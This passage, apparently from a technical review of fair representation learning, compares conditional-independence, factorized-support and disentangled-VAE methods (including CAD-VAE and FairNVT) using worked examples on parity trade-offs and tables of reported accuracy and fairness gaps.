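They work out a linear Gaussian case, which can again describe foot length (s₁) and height (s₂) with a correlation of 0.8. The measurements x₁ and x₂ are in standardised units and have independent errors with variance 0.1. The task is to estimate the true values from these measurements. The table compares the best linear estimates of foot length under three objectives. The first two percentages are the share of the variance in the true values that the estimates explain. The last column is the difference between people of above-average and below-average height in the share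 whose estimated foot length is above average.

| Objective | Estimated foot length | Variance explained, correlation 0.8 | Variance explained, no correlation | Gap between tall and short, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.81x₁ + 0.14x₂ | 91.9% | 87.6% | 61 points |
| Accuracy and I(z₁; z₂) = 0 | 1.07x₁ − 0.46x₂ | 69.8% | 65.0% | 31 points |
| Accuracy and conditional independence | 0.91x₁ | 90.9% | 90.9% | 55 points |

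(The paper gives the last weight as 1, but 0.91 is the value that explains 90.9% of the variance.)

The first estimate uses height as a proxy to compensate for errors in measuring the feet. If someone's height rises by one unit and their feet stay the same, the estimate rises by 0.14. The estimate also gets worse when the correlation disappears.

Requiring the parts to be independent makes the estimate subtract almost half a unit for every unit of height. This violates interventional parity more severely than the first estimate does, and accuracy falls sharply. The estimate also fails to achieve observational parity. Because z₂ measures height imperfectly, z₁ is uncorrelated with z₂ but still has a correlation of 0.47 with true height. Guessed groups have the same problem.

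The conditionally independent estimate does not respond to height, so it satisfies interventional parity. It also satisfies equalized odds, because among people with the same true foot length, it varies only with measurement error. But its observational gap is 55 points, close to the 59 points for true foot lengths.

In this example, conditional independence prevents either part from including the other measurement. Let z₁ = x₁ + kx₂ and z₂ = x₂ + mx₁. Among people with the same foot length, x₁ varies only through measurement error and has a variance of 0.1. Height still varies, so x₂ has a variance of 0.46. The covariance of z₁ and z₂ in this group is therefore 0.46k + 0.1m. Among people of the same height, it is 0.1k + 0.46m. Conditional independence requires both covariances to be zero, which happens only if k = m = 0.

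This calculation is not possible for images, so Funke and colleagues use an adversarial method. For each attribute, they select images from a batch that share the same value and shuffle that attribute's part of the code among them. A second network tries to distinguish the shuffled codes from the originals, and the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. They avoid variational autoencoders because the usual prior would push all latent dimensions towards unconditional independence.

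In the first image experiment, each image shows two handwritten MNIST digits side by side. Each digit is a 3 or an 8, partly covered so that 3s and 8s can be hard to tell apart. The two digits usually matched in the training images. Classifiers trained for accuracy alone, or with independent parts, did badly when the digits were correlated differently in the test images, while the conditional method was much more robust.

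The second experiment used CelebA faces, selected so that smiling correlated with being male. The classifier trained for accuracy alone failed to recognise 49% of the rare non-smiling men, compared with 25% for the conditional method. The conditional method also did better when only some labels were available, and it does not need labels for every attribute of the same image.

Funke and colleagues report accuracy on these images but not demographic parity. Their result for non-smiling men shows how differently the same errors can affect the two kinds of parity. If half of the people are men, half smile, and the correlation is 0.8, then 90% of men and 10% of women smile. Mistaking 49% of the non-smiling men for smiling would then raise the share of men classified as smiling by only about 5 percentage points, compared with almost 25 if half of the men smiled. Even a perfect classifier would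 have an observational gap of 80 points in the correlated data.

The method works only for categorical attributes, and the computation grows with the number of attributes and values. It also reduces accuracy if the correlation is stable and the observations are noisy, because the classifier can no longer use one attribute to help predict the other. In the foot length example, explained variance falls by one percentage point. For somebody who wants interventional parity, the purpose of the method is to remove this use of the sensitive factor.

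### Requiring only that every combination be possible

Roth and colleagues weaken the independence requirement in another way. They require the support of the code, which is the set of values that can occur regardless of how often, to be factorized. This means that every value of one latent dimension can occur with every value of the others. Correlated factors can meet this condition as long as unusual combinations, such as long feet on a short body, remain possible.

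Their penalty uses the Hausdorff distance between two sets, which is the largest distance from a point in either set to the nearest point in the other. For each pair of latent dimensions, the first set contains the codes that actually occur, and the second contains all recombinations of their values. Every real code is also a recombination, so the Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from a recombination to its nearest real code. Training minimises these distances over the pairs.

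Suppose foot length c₁ and height c₂ range from −1 to 1 and every combination occurs, however rarely. The disentangled code fills a square, so every recombination is a real code and the distance is 0. A code that instead stores overall size, (c₁ + c₂)/√2, and relative foot length, (c₁ − c₂)/√2, fills a diamond. Nobody can have both the largest overall size and the longest feet relative to height, so the corners of the surrounding square are empty. The distance from a corner to the diamond is 1. The penalty therefore favours the disentangled code, even if the factors are correlated.

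The result can reverse if unusual combinations never occur. Suppose foot length and height always differ by 0.2 or less. In the disentangled code, combining the longest feet with the shortest height gives a point 1.27 away from the nearest real person. The mixed code fills a long, narrow area that is almost a rectangle, so the corresponding distance is only 0.1. A finite dataset with a strong correlation can look like this, because very rare combinations may be missing. Unbounded factors cause another problem. If foot length and height were Gaussian, every combination of values would be possible in both codes, so the condition could not distinguish them.

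Despite these theoretical limits, Roth and colleagues report that in experiments the method improved disentanglement by more than 60% relative to existing methods in some settings, including ones with severe correlations. The penalty alone matched established methods, and adding it to their objectives could improve them. Classifiers trained on the resulting codes were more robust to changes in the correlation, especially large ones.

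In their abstract and conclusion, Roth and colleagues list gains in disentanglement and generalisation, but not in fairness. Better disentanglement would make interventional parity easier to achieve, but a classifier could still use the sensitive dimension as a proxy. The method does not aim at observational parity, since it allows the dimensions for y and s to be as correlated as the factors themselves.

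### A separate code for shared information

*CAD-VAE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds a part to the code to hold information that the target and the sensitive attribute share. The model is a variational autoencoder whose code has four parts: z_Y for the target, z_S for the sensitive attribute, z_R for the shared information, and z_X for everything else. If the target is attractiveness and the sensitive attribute is sex, for instance, a moustache is related to both and belongs in z_R. Training requires labels for y and s, so unlike with the Flexibly Fair VAE, one target must be chosen in advance.

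One classifier predicts y from z_Y and z_R, and another predicts s from z_S and z_R. The stated aim is that the two predictions should be independent given the shared code:

I(ŷ; ŝ | z_R) = 0.

The loss that Ma and colleagues actually minimise is different:

−H(ŷ | z_S) − H(ŝ | z_Y)

Here H is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about a prediction. Two opposing classifiers learn to predict y from z_S and s from z_Y, while the encoder learns to make their predictions as uncertain as possible. The loss omits the shared code, z_R. The stated justification is that −H(ŷ | z_S) is a lower bound on −H(ŷ | z_S, z_R), so the method minimises the bound instead. But reducing a lower bound does not necessarily reduce the quantity it bounds, a problem that Funke and colleagues point out for some methods of minimising mutual information.

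Conditional independence would allow z_Y to be correlated with s if z_R explained the correlation, but the simplified loss penalizes any information about s in z_Y, so shared information has to move to z_R. Another term rewards the information that z_Y and z_S add about y and s when z_R is already known, which prevents z_R from containing all the information.

### Can a prediction use the shared code and satisfy parity?

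In general, a useful prediction from z_Y and z_R cannot satisfy observational parity. Suppose z_R is either 0 or 1, and z_Y is independent of both z_R and s. Then the gap in positive predictions between the two groups is

[p(ŷ = 1 | z_R = 1) − p(ŷ = 1 | z_R = 0)] × [p(z_R = 1 | s = 1) − p(z_R = 1 | s = 0)].

The first factor measures how much the predictions depend on the shared code, and the second how much the shared code depends on the group. If z_R contains shared information and the classifier uses it, neither is zero. (With more than two values of z_R, their effects could cancel out, but nothing in training for accuracy would make them do so.)

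In the hiring example, let z_R record whether an applicant has had access to training. Suppose 87.5% of group 1 and 12.5% of group 0 have had access, and 90% of people with access and 10% of people without it are qualified. These figures give the base rates of 80% and 20%. A classifier that predicts every qualification correctly has a gap of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, the full difference in base rates.

A classifier that receives only z_Y has no gap, but it cannot distinguish applicants with access from those without. Applying the argument behind the base-rate bound to access instead of group shows that its accuracy is at most 60%, below the 70% that observational parity between the groups would allow. Removing everything shared with s can therefore reduce accuracy more than parity requires.

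Whether a prediction that uses z_R could satisfy interventional parity depends on what counts as a separate factor. The prediction stays the same if access to training is held fixed when the group changes, but it can change if access changes with the group. In the CelebA image experiments, replacing z_S and z_R together gave women make-up and men moustaches. Someone would have to decide whether such features are legitimate grounds for a prediction or part of the sensitive attribute.

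In their fairness tests, Ma and colleagues give the downstream classifier only z_Y, so the reported scores do not show how fair predictions would be if the classifier used the shared code.

### CAD-VAE's accuracy and fairness

The next table gives the results from the published version of *CAD-VAE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which compares its method with six others. For two groups, the demographic parity gap is twice the pairwise unfairness score. The equalized odds gap is the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates.

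| Dataset, target and sensitive attribute | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap | Demographic parity gap | Smallest demographic parity gap among the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: smiling, sex | 93.9% | 0.021 | 0.065 | 0.051, with 83.9% accuracy |
| UTKFace: over 35, sex | 82.8% | 0.045 | 0.137 | 0.134, with 72.0% accuracy |
| Dogs and Cats: species, fur colour | 78.1% | 0.048 | 0.069 | 0.038, with 68.9% accuracy |
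| Coloured MNIST: digit, colour | 98.4% | 0.076 | 0.108 | 0.092, with 95.2% accuracy |

CAD-VAE had the highest accuracy and the smallest equalized odds gap on all four datasets, but never the smallest demographic parity gap. The methods with the smallest demographic parity gaps were less accurate, as the conflict between accuracy and observational parity would suggest. According to the preprint, the team tuned every method for equalized odds, so the table does not show the best demographic parity each could achieve.

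In the standard MNIST experiment, 70% of the training images of each digit had that digit's typical colour. When 95% did, CAD-VAE had the smallest demographic parity gap, at 0.167, and the highest accuracy, at 86.7%. The Flexibly Fair VAE had a gap of 0.213 and an accuracy of 74.4%.

These figures should be read with some caution. Between the preprint and the published version, CAD-VAE's accuracy on CelebA rose from 92.3% to 93.9% and its demographic parity gap fell from 0.112 to 0.065. Its accuracy also rose on the other three datasets. But its equalized odds gaps and all the results for the other methods stayed the same.

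The published CelebA figures for CAD-VAE are also hard to reconcile with those for FADES, an earlier method with a shared code, in the same table. If equalized odds held exactly, the demographic parity gap would be (TPR − FPR) × the difference in base rates. A violation of equalized odds can change this by at most the equalized odds gap. About half of the people in CelebA smile, so TPR − FPR is roughly 1 minus twice the error rate. FADES has an accuracy of 91.8%, an equalized odds gap of 0.034 and a demographic parity gap of 0.135, which implies that men and women differ by at least 12 percentage points in how often they smile. The published figures for CAD-VAE imply a difference of at most 10 points, while those in the preprint allow up to 16, so the preprint figures are more plausible.

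There is a similar question about the MNIST figures. In the test images, colours are evenly distributed within every digit. The demographic parity gap is then an average of the gaps within each true digit, so it should not exceed the equalized odds gap. However, the reported gaps are 0.108 for demographic parity and 0.076 for equalized odds. Ma and colleagues may have combined the ten digits and ten colours differently for the two measures.

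The preprint also includes three other CelebA targets with sex as the sensitive attribute. CAD-VAE had the smallest demographic parity gap for all three: 0.137 for blond hair, 0.155 for being young and 0.290 for being labelled attractive. Because the classifier received only z_Y, the gap of 0.290 means that z_Y must still have contained substantial information about sex, despite the loss meant to remove it.

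### New methods in 2026

*FairSplit* (2026) decomposes the embedding space to separate sensitive information for fair classification. *FairNVT* (2026) applies a similar idea to vision transformers. It computes one embedding for the task and another for the sensitive attribute, adds Gaussian noise to the sensitive one, and encourages the two to be orthogonal.

The theoretical motivation is a bound on the demographic parity gap for any classifier that uses a representation z:

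gap ≤ TV(p(z | s = 0), p(z | s = 1)).

The difference in a classifier's positive prediction rates between two groups is at most the total variation distance between the groups' representations. This bound is useful because it covers every downstream classifier, but when y and the sensitive attribute are correlated, making it small means losing information about y. In the hiring example, a representation that reveals y exactly has a distance of at least 0.6. Orthogonality and noise reduce the representation's dependence on the sensitive attribute but may not eliminate it, so the bound can remain large in practice.

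*Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) instead allows for different base rates by comparing only patients with the same disease label. The method learns a disease representation and a demographic representation, subtracts the class average from each, and penalises the remaining covariance:

L = (1/(|C|h²)) Σ_c ‖Z_d⁽ᶜ⁾ (Z_a⁽ᶜ⁾)ᵀ‖²

Here C is the set of disease classes and h is the dimension of each representation. The matrices Z_d⁽ᶜ⁾ and Z_a⁽ᶜ⁾ contain the centred disease and demographic representations of the patients in class c. The penalty changes only the disease representation, because training treats the demographic one as fixed in this term.

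If older patients have a disease more often, the disease representation can differ between age groups without penalty, but it should not vary with age among patients with the same diagnosis. Zero covariance rules out only linear relationships, so a second penalty compares distances between patients. It discourages the model from placing patients close together in the disease representation because they are demographically similar.

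If the disease and demographic representations were fully independent within each class, and the demographic representation captured the sensitive attributes completely, any diagnosis based on the disease representation would satisfy equalized odds. It would not satisfy demographic parity if disease rates differed between groups, but in that case equal rates of positive diagnoses would require misdiagnosing some patients.
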